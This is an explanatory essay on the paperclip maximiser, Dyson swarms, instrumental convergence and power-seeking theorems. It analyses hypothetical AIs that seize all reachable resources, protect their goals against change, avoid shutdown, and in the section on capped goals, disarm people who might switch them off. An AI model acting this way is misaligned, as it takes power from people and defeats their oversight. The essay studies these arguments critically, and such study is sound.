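# Paperclip maximisers and Dyson swarms as end states of unconstrained AI resource use

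## Where the two thought experiments come from and what each says

The paperclip maximiser and the Dyson swarm are thought experiments about using matter and energy on the largest scale that physics allows. A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical, very capable AI whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and together capture most of its light. Each can illustrate an end state, the condition that a process of resource use settles into when only physics limits it.

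Discussions of advanced AI often join the two thought experiments because a machine trying to convert a solar system into anything would need power, and the Sun is by far the largest source nearby. But they originated separately, more than forty years apart, and address different questions. The paperclip maximiser is about what an AI might want, while the Dyson swarm is about how much energy anyone could get, whether human, alien or machine. Proof that the Sun's whole output could be captured would give no reason to think that an AI would capture it.

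A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. For a paperclip maximiser, paperclips are the final goal. Steel and electricity are instrumental, and the machine would stop using steel as soon as it found a better material. A utility function represents the final goal by giving each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. "Wants" here is shorthand for a pattern in what the system chooses, whether or not it has feelings.

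### The paperclip maximiser

The earliest confirmed mention of a paperclip maximiser is in a message Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, sent to the Extropians list, a mailing list for futurists, on 11 March 2003. He mentioned in passing a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and gave no sign that he was introducing a new idea. Later in the thread he named AIXI-tl, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent, as an example of a system that would be superhumanly effective and hostile without being sentient.

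Most people cite the version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper that the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August 2003. It is unclear who had the idea first. Yudkowsky's message is more than four months older than the conference, but conference papers are submitted well ahead of time, and Bostrom may have written his before or after the message. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites two texts by Yudkowsky but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky has said that as far as he knows the idea is his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find a still earlier message in which he remembered setting it out. None has publicly turned up.

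Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips in only two sentences. The first is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from other technologies, one of which is that its motives need not resemble ours. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could plausibly wish only to serve humanity, but could equally have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. The second is in a discussion of what could go wrong, in which well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

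Between those two sentences, Bostrom argues that such a goal would last. An agent judges every option, including changing its own goal, by the goal it has now. If it wants X, and coming to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Bostrom finds this reassuring, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on not to get rid of its friendliness, but the same reasoning protects a goal of making paperclips. Retellings tend to omit his condition that the argument applies to a system with a definite, explicitly stated top goal, which he doubts human beings have. He recommends building superintelligence with such a goal. The paper concludes that developing superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the overall risk.

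Bostrom's paper has only half a sentence on how a machine whose goal is to make paperclips ends up consuming the Earth. He and others explained only later why more matter and energy are useful for nearly any open-ended goal.

A later reference article gives the thought experiment a more exact form. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, written with others, defines an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its utility function is linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If *n* paperclips ever exist, and the first lasts *t*₁ seconds, the second *t*₂ and so on, then

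U = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ

and the agent picks whichever action gives U the highest expected value. "Linear" is the important word. The trillionth paperclip adds as much to U as the first did, if it lasts as long, so the agent never reaches a point at which further paperclips are worth less to it. Because duration counts too, one paperclip that survives for a thousand years is worth a thousand that survive for one, which gives the agent a reason to guard its stock as well as enlarge it. The agent need not be all-knowing. It may misjudge what its actions will lead to, and the definition requires only that, of two actions it has evaluated, it prefers the one that it expects to yield more paperclips.

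Readers have drawn two different lessons from the story. In Bostrom's version, the designers specify the wrong goal and the machine pursues exactly what they wrote. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had another failure in mind, in which the designers lose control of the goal the system acquires. They train it towards some sensible purpose, but training produces a goal that nobody chose and that looks random from outside. The way to satisfy that goal with the least material happens to be making a tiny molecular structure shaped something like a paperclip. This version doesn't involve an office-supplies company, and Yudkowsky later came to prefer the word "squiggles". Researchers now call Bostrom's case a failure of outer alignment and Yudkowsky's a failure of inner alignment.

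Yudkowsky's account of what he meant dates from 2018, fifteen years after the March 2003 message, and the original sentence fits either lesson. The difference still matters because wording the goal more carefully would help against the mistake Bostrom describes, but not if training never gave the system the stated goal. Both stories have the same implication for resource use, since an AI maximising molecular squiggles would have as much use for the planet as one maximising paperclips.

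### The Dyson swarm

The idea of enclosing stars to catch their light comes from fiction. In the novel *Star Maker* (1937), the British writer and philosopher Olaf Stapledon described a galaxy in which "a gauze of light traps" surrounded every solar system and put the escaping energy to intelligent use, dimming the whole galaxy. *Olaf Stapledon's Cosmology of Peace*, in The Nation, points out that the phrase is half a sentence in a long book. The physicist Freeman Dyson credited Stapledon and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Dyson, Freeman J*, thought "Stapledon sphere" was a better name than "Dyson sphere".

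Dyson's contribution was to put numbers to the idea. *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, his one-page report in *Science* in June 1960, was about how to find extraterrestrials. Two other physicists, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, had recently proposed listening for radio signals, but that works only if somebody is transmitting. Dyson wanted a sign that aliens would give off whether they meant to or not.

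Dyson reasoned that industry develops quickly compared with the life of a star, so any aliens we detect have probably existed for millions of years and are far ahead of us. He then adopted as a "reasonable working hypothesis" that they would have expanded to the limits set by Malthusian principles, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it presses on the means of subsistence. For Dyson the ultimate limits were the supplies of matter and energy, and he used our Solar System as the model. In 1960 humanity was drawing on the Earth's biosphere, about 5 × 10^16 kilograms of material, and using at a generous estimate 10^13 watts. The supplies available in the Solar System are the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10^27 kilograms, and the output of the Sun, 4 × 10^26 watts.

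Dyson expected readers to balk at the notion of Jupiter as a raw material, and gave three calculations to show that exploitation on this scale is "not absurd":

- **Time.** At 1 percent growth a year, population and industry expand by a factor of 10^12 in roughly 3,000 years. The exact figure is a little under 2,800.
- **Energy.** Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would cost about 10^37 joules, which is what the Sun radiates in 800 years.
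- **Material.** Jupiter's mass, spread over a spherical shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to two tonnes per square metre. That makes a layer 2 to 3 metres thick, enough to live in and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight that falls on its inner side.

Dyson found it remarkable that these quantities fit together. If the available planet had been a thousand times lighter, the layer would have been a few millimetres thick, which might be enough to catch light but not to house anybody. From this fit he concluded that Malthusian pressure would drive an intelligent species to build such a habitat within a few thousand years of industrialising. The habitat would have to radiate away all the energy it took in. It would appear as a dark object about the size of the Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 kelvin, giving off as much power as the hidden star but as infrared light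 at around 10 microns. The Earth's atmosphere lets through radiation between 8 and 12 microns, so astronomers could start looking with existing telescopes.

Dyson's calculations show that a species growing at 1 percent a year would have enough matter and energy to continue for about three millennia. His conclusion also depends on the Malthusian premise that a species would keep growing, which he assumed. He wrote of our own case, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system," but a few paragraphs later he wrote that "any intelligent species" should be found in such a habitat a few thousand years after its industry begins, which taken literally would include us.

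Dyson's report doesn't mention AI. In it, a growing population drives the expansion and builds the swarm as a place to live. Presenting the swarm as the end state of an AI therefore keeps Dyson's physics but replaces his motive, and the new motive needs its own argument. The shift from living space to machinery was under way by the 1990s. In *HISTORY*, a short history of the idea in an online message, Bradbury (1999) suggested that one could remove the human inhabitants and fill the structure with computing engines. In *Dyson Spheres*, a review by an astronomer, Wright (2020) credits the same Robert Bradbury with "Matrioshka brains", nested shells of machinery that would use a star's light to do as much computation as possible.

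Many of Dyson's first readers thought he meant a solid ball around the Sun. According to Bradbury, the misunderstanding began within weeks, when a reporter for *Science News* used the word "ball", and physicists then objected that such a structure could not hold together. Dyson answered the letters to *Science* that same year. According to Wright, he called a rigid shell or ring "mechanically impossible" and said he had envisaged a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. He added that the infrared glow would be the same regardless of how or why the swarm was built, and that finding such a glow would not by itself prove that intelligence had produced it.

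Dyson was still correcting the record in a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*. He blamed his own phrase "artificial biosphere", which science fiction writers had turned into a rigid object, and said that he did not altogether approve of the name they gave it. He also recalled a later paper in which he had shown that one could in principle dismantle a planet by spinning it until it flew apart. He "wasn't advocating that", only noting that aliens might have done it. Readers of the 1960 text had some reason to picture a shell. Bradbury remarks that Dyson took care never to use the word "sphere", but Dyson did write of "a spherical shell revolving around the sun" and of making it comfortably habitable. The name does not seem to have come from novelists either, since the first use of "Dyson sphere" that Wright could find in the literature is by an astronomer, Nikolai Kardashev,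 in 1964.

### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet scientist Kardashev asked how far away we could pick up another civilisation's radio signals. That distance depends on how much power the senders have, so he sorted civilisations by power use. The astronomer Ćirković (2016) quotes his definitions. Type I has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", which Kardashev put at about 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II can harness the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10^26 watts. Type III has energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts. A complete Dyson swarm around the Sun would make its owner a Type II civilisation.

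In the original scheme, humanity was already more or less at Type I in 1964. The usual statement today, that Type I means commanding the energy of a whole planet and that we have yet to reach it, comes from later revisions. According to Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), writers have mostly paraphrased Kardashev loosely instead of quoting him. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed setting Type I at 10^16 watts and separating the types by factors of 10^10. On his scale, a civilisation using P watts is rated (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, which allows fractions. Others have since tied Type I to the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is more than ten times Sagan's figure.

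Solar luminosity is the Sun's total power output. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of it and reflects about 30 percent of that back into space.

| Quantity | Power (watts) | Multiple of world energy use | Number on Sagan's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use | about 2 × 10^13 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | about 1.2 × 10^17 | about 6,000 | 1.1 |
| Solar luminosity | about 3.8 × 10^26 | about 19 trillion | 2.1 |

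Most of the gap is between the second and third rows, because the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Steady growth would close it surprisingly fast. At Dyson's growth rate of 1 percent a year, world energy use would equal the sunlight absorbed by the Earth in about 870 years and the Sun's whole output in about 3,100. Kardashev used the same rate but started from the lower energy use of 1964, and got 3,200 years to reach Type II and 5,800 to reach Type III.

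## Why an AI with a trivial goal would want all the matter and energy it can reach

Dyson's growing population needs room, but nothing about paperclips obviously calls for a planet. The usual argument that a paperclip maximiser would take one anyway has four premises:

1. A very capable AI can have an arbitrary final goal, such as making paperclips.
2. More matter and energy help with almost any final goal.
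3. The AI is able to take them.
4. Nothing in its goal counts against taking them.

The conclusion is that the AI takes everything it can reach. The first premise is only about what can exist, so the argument is about how a certain kind of machine would behave, not whether anyone will build one.

### Whether a very intelligent machine could care only about paperclips

According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent AI could have a trivial goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis as the view that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no restriction, in principle, on what its final goal can be. The name comes from geometry, because the thesis treats intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with possible agents at almost any point on the graph. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated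 goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a mind able to outthink humanity could still pursue paperclips, though many people first object that it would surely notice they are worthless. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and nothing in that skill selects the ends. He draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On Hume's view, a machine could know that people consider a universe of paperclips a waste, and treat this as one more fact to plan around. The researcher Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis on similar lines. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* he suggests replacing the word "intelligence" with "efficiency", because "intelligence" has too many associations.

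Philosophers who reject Hume's theory of motivation can object that if there are moral facts, and fully understanding them motivates anyone to act on them, a sufficiently intelligent machine would seem bound to give up paperclips. Bostrom replies that the machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral belief, or might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom can agree, because the man might still be excellent at getting what he wants.

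The reply works, but only by making the thesis modest. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), points out how heavily it relies on supposing that a superintelligence *could* have final goals that are stable and override everything else. Bostrom himself notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. The thought experiment needs only that possibility, but a forecast would need a reason to expect such a goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers it a fair worry that a system trained for some task is more likely to end up with that task as its goal than with a goal picked at random.

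### Why matter and energy would help

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first sustained case for the second premise in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. By "drives" he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a system with a harmless goal could still do harm.

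Bostrom reworked this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas people file tax returns without any urge to do so, because filing serves many of their goals.

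Bostrom argues that an AI with mature technology could turn matter and energy into nearly anything, including faster computers, spare copies of itself and defences. Getting more would take far less effort once it could build a probe that copies itself, since one successful launch could in time settle a large part of the universe. Extra resources would then be worth having even if each addition helped only slightly. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goals concern only its home planet could still use the rest of the cosmos to compute better ways of arranging that planet and to guard it.

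A chess novice can't foresee the moves of a much stronger program, but can predict with great confidence who will win. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, use this comparison to answer some critics' objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Their paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) states the argument about resources mathematically.

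### A toy universe

The model universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up resources while others yield them. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there.

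Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that an agent will often take resources from a region even when it is indifferent to what happens there. They call a plan that returns at least as many resources as it uses a "cheap lunch". Making solar panels, for instance, takes energy, but the panels later produce more. If a region offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is because extra resources add to the plans available and never remove any, and an indifferent agent loses nothing by whatever it does to the region.

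The simplest illustration, the Bit Universe, shows how agents with opposite goals come to want the same thing. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell starts as a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a cell, which yields one unit of energy and leaves the cell permanently blank. It can also use one unit to flip a cell between 0 and 1.

A simple example has two "home" regions of ten cells each, which together hold ten 1s and ten 0s, and a third region of ten cells, the "meadow". One agent wants as many 1s as possible in the home regions, and the other wants as many 0s. Neither cares about the meadow. Each has its own copy of the universe and starts with no energy.

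If the first agent stays out of the meadow, it has to burn its own cells for energy. Its best option is to burn five of its ten 0s and flip the other five, which leaves fifteen 1s and five blanks. If it burns all ten cells of the meadow instead, it can flip all ten 0s and finish with twenty 1s. The other agent's calculation is symmetrical.

| Agent's goal | Best result leaving the meadow alone | Best result burning the meadow |
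|---|---|---|
| As many 1s as possible | 15 | 20 |
| As many 0s as possible | 15 | 20 |

The two agents want incompatible things, but they gain five cells each from the same resource and both leave the meadow blank. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that this is typical. If every region has *m* cells and the other regions contain at least *m* 0s, an agent that wants 1s burns all the cells, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to.

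The model makes the strong assumptions that the agent always finds the best plan, stands outside the universe it acts on, and cares only about how things end up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious, and that the model may be of little use for predicting what an agent with limited reasoning would manage to do.

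### How many goals favour keeping options open

The Bit Universe shows what follows from particular goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and his group tried to count goals instead. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Such a process has a finite list of states, actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts.

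They define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards fall at random between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state the agent is stuck in. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

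A small example illustrates the main result. An agent at a fork can go left, to a single state it can never leave, or right, where it can choose among three states and stay in whichever it likes. It tries to maximise its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states, and each is a different goal. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18, so going right is best for three quarters of the goals. The sizes of the rewards make no difference. Whenever left is best, swapping its reward with one on the right makes right best.

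Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, separate set, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the larger set as the smaller. Shutdown is a dead end, like the left branch of the fork, so in environments with this structure most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, one turn leads straight to a ghost and the others leave thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones very different from the game's real score.

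The theorems don't quite establish the second premise, because they are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that this extends to accumulating resources, and only for agents that give the distant future nearly full weight. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. And by "most" they mean a count in which every shuffling of the rewards has equal weight, although they acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

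The results are even weaker evidence about trained systems, because they cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner extended the theory to learned policies in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but counting possible goals can't show which of them a particular training process will produce.

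### The case that goals diverge

Gallow thinks the thesis of instrumental convergence is mostly false. He distinguishes the claim that resources would be valuable to *have* from the claim that it would be rational to *pursue* them. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would only delay the delivery. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims, and doubts that the formal results support the argument built on them.

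Gallow then tests the thesis by treating a superintelligence's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, which he argues we should do if we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. He gives every "world", meaning a way that everything could turn out, an independent random score, with no world favoured in advance. For any two courses of action, such as stripping a solar system and leaving it alone, the random desires are then equally likely to favour either one.

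Turner's group reached a different result from Gallow because their agents value different things. An agent in their model, or in the Bit Universe, cares about the states it reaches, not how it reaches them. Gallow's agent can care about the choice itself. For example, a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms.

Resources are mainly useful for later choices, so a one-off decision is a poor test, and Gallow also considers sequences of decisions. There he finds some convergence, as agents with random desires tend to leave less to chance, preserve their own desires, and favour options that lead to further choices. For example, such an agent might be offered one prize a day for five days, with the game ending when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it has only a one in five chance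 of taking the first. This is close to what Turner's group found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards resources, or even towards survival. Suppose that an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Agents with random desires will mostly choose roulette, because it can lead to more choices.

This is a good objection to inferring that an AI will want resources when we know nothing about its goal, but it has much less force against the paperclip maximiser. Nearly all of Gallow's random desires are patternless, so a world with a billion paperclips might score high and an otherwise identical world with one more might score low. A paperclip maximiser's utility function rises with every paperclip, so worlds in which the machine has more material to work with systematically score higher. The same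 is true of a machine that wants as many digits of pi as possible, since it needs computers to calculate the digits and somewhere to store them. Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" looks safe if it means goals of making as much as possible of something that takes matter or energy to produce, but doubtful if it means nearly everything an agent could conceivably want.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the accounts he examines, one based on probability and one on fit, supports the dangerous conclusion. The paperclip maximiser's utility function supplies an account, because an action promotes the goal if it raises expected utility, but other agents may have no such measure.

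### Whether the AI could take them

The strength of the second premise depends largely on the third. Gallow's billionaire example would look different if becoming a billionaire were quick and certain to succeed. Bostrom similarly limits his strongest claims to an AI that can acquire resources easily and has no serious rivals. An agent without the technology to expand easily may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes, and one that starts late may find that others have already claimed everything within reach.

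The philosopher Christian Tarsney develops this point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He models an agent's series of choices as a finite decision tree, lets the agent value the final outcomes in any way, and distinguishes three strengths of convergence. He thinks there is "something importantly right" about the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that such results better predict an AI's behaviour the more chance it has of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument is therefore strongest for the machine in the thought experiment and much weaker for an AI whose bids for power would probably bring it only a little.

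J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser both argued that trade and cooperation also help with most goals, so powerful systems would have reason to behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade and cooperation are useful, but an agent in their model trades only while trade brings in more than taking by force would. Hall and Waser are therefore right about a machine roughly as strong as its trading partners, but under the third premise the AI is far stronger.

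Gallow argues that what counts as a drawback depends on what an agent wants, so anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would see only minor drawbacks in anything it does has assumed something about its desires. We know the paperclip maximiser's desires by definition, and the only drawback it recognises is losing paperclips it could otherwise have made. It would therefore mine an asteroid whenever doing so produced more paperclips than using the same material and time in another way.

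### Whether anything in its goal counts against it

Some goals clearly fail the fourth premise, such as LessWrong Wiki's example, in *Basic AI drives*, of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. Goals that an AI can fully satisfy are a more important exception. Other agents fall between these exceptions and the pure maximiser, because they want more resources but also care somewhat about whatever they would have to destroy to get them.

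The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think there may be a large middle ground in which an AI desires power, but not strongly enough to wipe out humanity. They compare such an AI to a nation state, which may seek power without destroying its competitors, partly because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people abroad.

A theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares covers this case. For example, suppose the agent that wants 1s also values an untouched meadow at four points, all of which it loses if it burns a single cell. Leaving the meadow alone is worth 15 + 4 = 19 and burning all of it is worth 20, so the agent burns it. If the agent valued the meadow at six points, leaving it alone would be worth 21, and the agent would do that instead. In general, the agent strips a region whenever it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose by changing that region.

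A fixed amount of concern for other things may not be enough to restrain an AI with a paperclip goal, because the gains from ignoring that concern grow with the resources available. If every region were a hundred times larger, burning the meadow would gain 500 cells instead of 5, and a six-point bonus for sparing it would no longer protect it. Modest goodwill can restrain a state whose ambitions level off and whose rivals can hit back. But if a machine values the trillionth paperclip as highly as the first, its concern for other things would have to grow with the stakes to restrain it.

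### Whether the goal would last

Beyond the four premises, the conclusion requires that the AI keep wanting paperclips while it takes everything within reach, which would take far longer than any human project. Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to refuse a change of goal because it judges the change by the goal it has now.

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an AI to keep its goal. Their argument relies on a distinction between choosing suitable means to one's ends and choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Instrumental rationality is only the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone has it "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". If an AI drops its paperclip goal on Monday, it makes no paperclips on Tuesday,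 but by then it has no goal that requires any. Southan and colleagues conclude that the AI never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

The natural reply is that the agent makes its mistake while it still has the goal. A critic on the forum LessWrong adapts an example from the paper by Southan and colleagues. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. On the first day she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses the button. Pressing it is a necessary means to her end, so the critic concludes that not pressing it is irrational on that day. Southan and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They answer that an agent can't have failed at a goal by abandoning it while it still has the goal, because the failure always comes afterwards. The critic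 responds that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, regardless of when the failure comes.

The critic has the stronger argument where the agent cares about how the future turns out. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what having a goal involves. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion explains that an agent might judge the whole future by the goal it has today, or judge each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. The first kind of agent protects its goal, while the second would prefer to switch at once to one that is very easy to achieve. Southan agrees in the discussion that AIs of the first kind are plausible and that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but he claims that instrumental rationality alone doesn't oblige an agent to keep one.

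The paperclip maximiser belongs to the first sort by definition, so it would protect its goal. Even Gallow's agents with random desires tend to keep those desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and end up with a third. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, keeping its desires is the better choice two times out of three.

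## Which goals stop at enough and which do not

A paperclip maximiser never has enough because its utility function is linear, so each extra paperclip adds as much value as the last. A bounded goal is one that an agent can fully meet, or whose value levels off, so that more resources stop helping. Whether an AI built to make paperclips would need a planet's resources depends on which kind of goal it has.

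The table compares four such machines. For simplicity, it shows only the number of paperclips, not how long they last. Each paperclip weighs one gram, so a million need a tonne of steel, and a pile with the mass of Jupiter contains about 2 × 10^30. Every machine can expand without opposition and has an exact count of the paperclips it has made.

| Goal | Utility of *n* paperclips | Score for a million | Score for a Jupiter's mass | How much of the Solar System it would use |
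|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *n* | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10^30 | All it can reach |
| Diminishing returns | log₁₀ *n* | 6 | 30.3 | All it can reach |
| Capped at a million | *n*, up to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | A tonne of steel, plus tools |
| Steeply discounted | *n* / 2^*t*, if they take *t* days to make | 1,000,000 if made at once | 3 × 10^−80 if they take a year | Whatever it can quickly turn into paperclips |

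The discounting machine leaves Jupiter alone because taking a planet apart is slow. Its paperclips lose half their value for every day they take to make, so if the job takes more than 101 days, a Jupiter's mass of them is worth less than a single paperclip today. But the discount has to be steep compared with the machine's growth. If the machine could double its factories in half a day, it would do better to build factories first and keep building them until growth slowed. A discount of 1 percent a year would hardly restrain it. A Jupiter's mass of paperclips 3,000 years away, roughly the time Dyson allowed for growth, would still be worth more than 10^17 paperclips today.

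Diminishing returns don't stop a machine either, if it has no other goals. The logarithmic machine scores only five times as much for turning Jupiter into paperclips as for making a million paperclips, but it still takes Jupiter because more paperclips always score higher. The two machines behave differently when they could lose what they have. Suppose each owns a million paperclips and can stake all but one of them on an attempt to seize Jupiter. The linear machine would accept a one in 10^24 chance of success. The logarithmic machine would need a chance of about one in five, which is far more cautious but still reckless by most people's standards.

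The research organisation Forethought, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), recommends training AIs towards a utility function that levels off much sooner:

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. The whole universe has a utility of at most 1, so the attempt has an expected utility of at most 0.5. An offer of about $394 has a slightly higher expected utility, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will pay. An AI with linear utility would accept only an offer of more than half the universe.

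The offer works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would not restrain a machine that was almost certain to win. Forethought's proposal mainly concerns deals with the weaker systems that come before such a machine. Too much caution could also make the offer fail, because an AI with a much higher α might prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394.

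### Whether a capped goal really stops

The capped machine can stop after using a tonne of steel only because it knows when it has finished. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a real machine could never be completely sure, because its memories might be false or it might have hallucinated the whole production run. If it cares only about having a million paperclips, it gains a little by checking again and nothing by stopping, so it keeps building sensors and computers to reduce the remaining doubt. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, uses a target of ten paperclips. The LessWrong wiki's paperclip maximiser page gives a similar example from pure mathematics, in which an AI with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might convert all available mass into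 computer processors.

Some arithmetic shows when the machine would stop. Let it score 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and let *c* be the amount of score it gives up for each kilogram of material it uses. A further check that uses *R* kilograms and raises the probability of success by Δ*p* is worth making only if

Δ*p* > *c* × *R*

Bostrom's machine has *c* = 0, so any gain in probability justifies using any amount of resources. It would use up a planet to remove a doubt of one in a trillion trillion. If *c* is above zero, the machine stops, because checking can't raise the probability by more than the doubt that remains. It therefore never uses more resources on checking than that doubt divided by *c*.

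Suppose the machine's doubt is one in a million and *c*, the penalty per kilogram, is 10^−12. The machine will use at most 1,000 tonnes of material on checking, however poor its methods. If each kilogram of equipment catches nine tenths of the remaining errors, it stops after six kilograms, because the penalty for a seventh would exceed the benefit. If *c* is only 10^−30, the upper limit rises to 10^24 kilograms, about a sixth of the Earth's mass. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds for a machine that has no penalty for using resources. A small penalty is enough to block it, but someone has to choose one that is not extremely small.

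Even a machine with *c* = 0 would stop if further checking endangered the paperclips. When the remaining doubt is one in a billion, seizing a continent to build sensors can add at most one in a billion to the chance of success. If the seizure is more likely than that to provoke people into melting the paperclips down, the machine does better to leave things alone, though this protects people only while they can still harm the machine.

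The same consideration can also make a capped goal more dangerous. Until the machine finishes, the chance that someone will switch it off is probably a much larger source of doubt than miscounting. Disarming everyone first might remove more doubt than any number of recounts, and capping the number of paperclips does not change that. A cap also does not help against rivals, because competition can itself create unlimited demand for resources.

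A deadline is a better safeguard against endless checking. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at midnight tonight, nothing the machine does tomorrow can affect the result. It may still seize whatever would help, but only until midnight. "As soon as possible" sets no such limit, so once Gallow's machine has delivered its quart of milk, it could spend forever confirming that it did. A goal that repeats, such as a million paperclips every year, discourages reckless checking because an accident this year would harm next year's production, but it also gives the machine a reason to secure steel for all the years to come.

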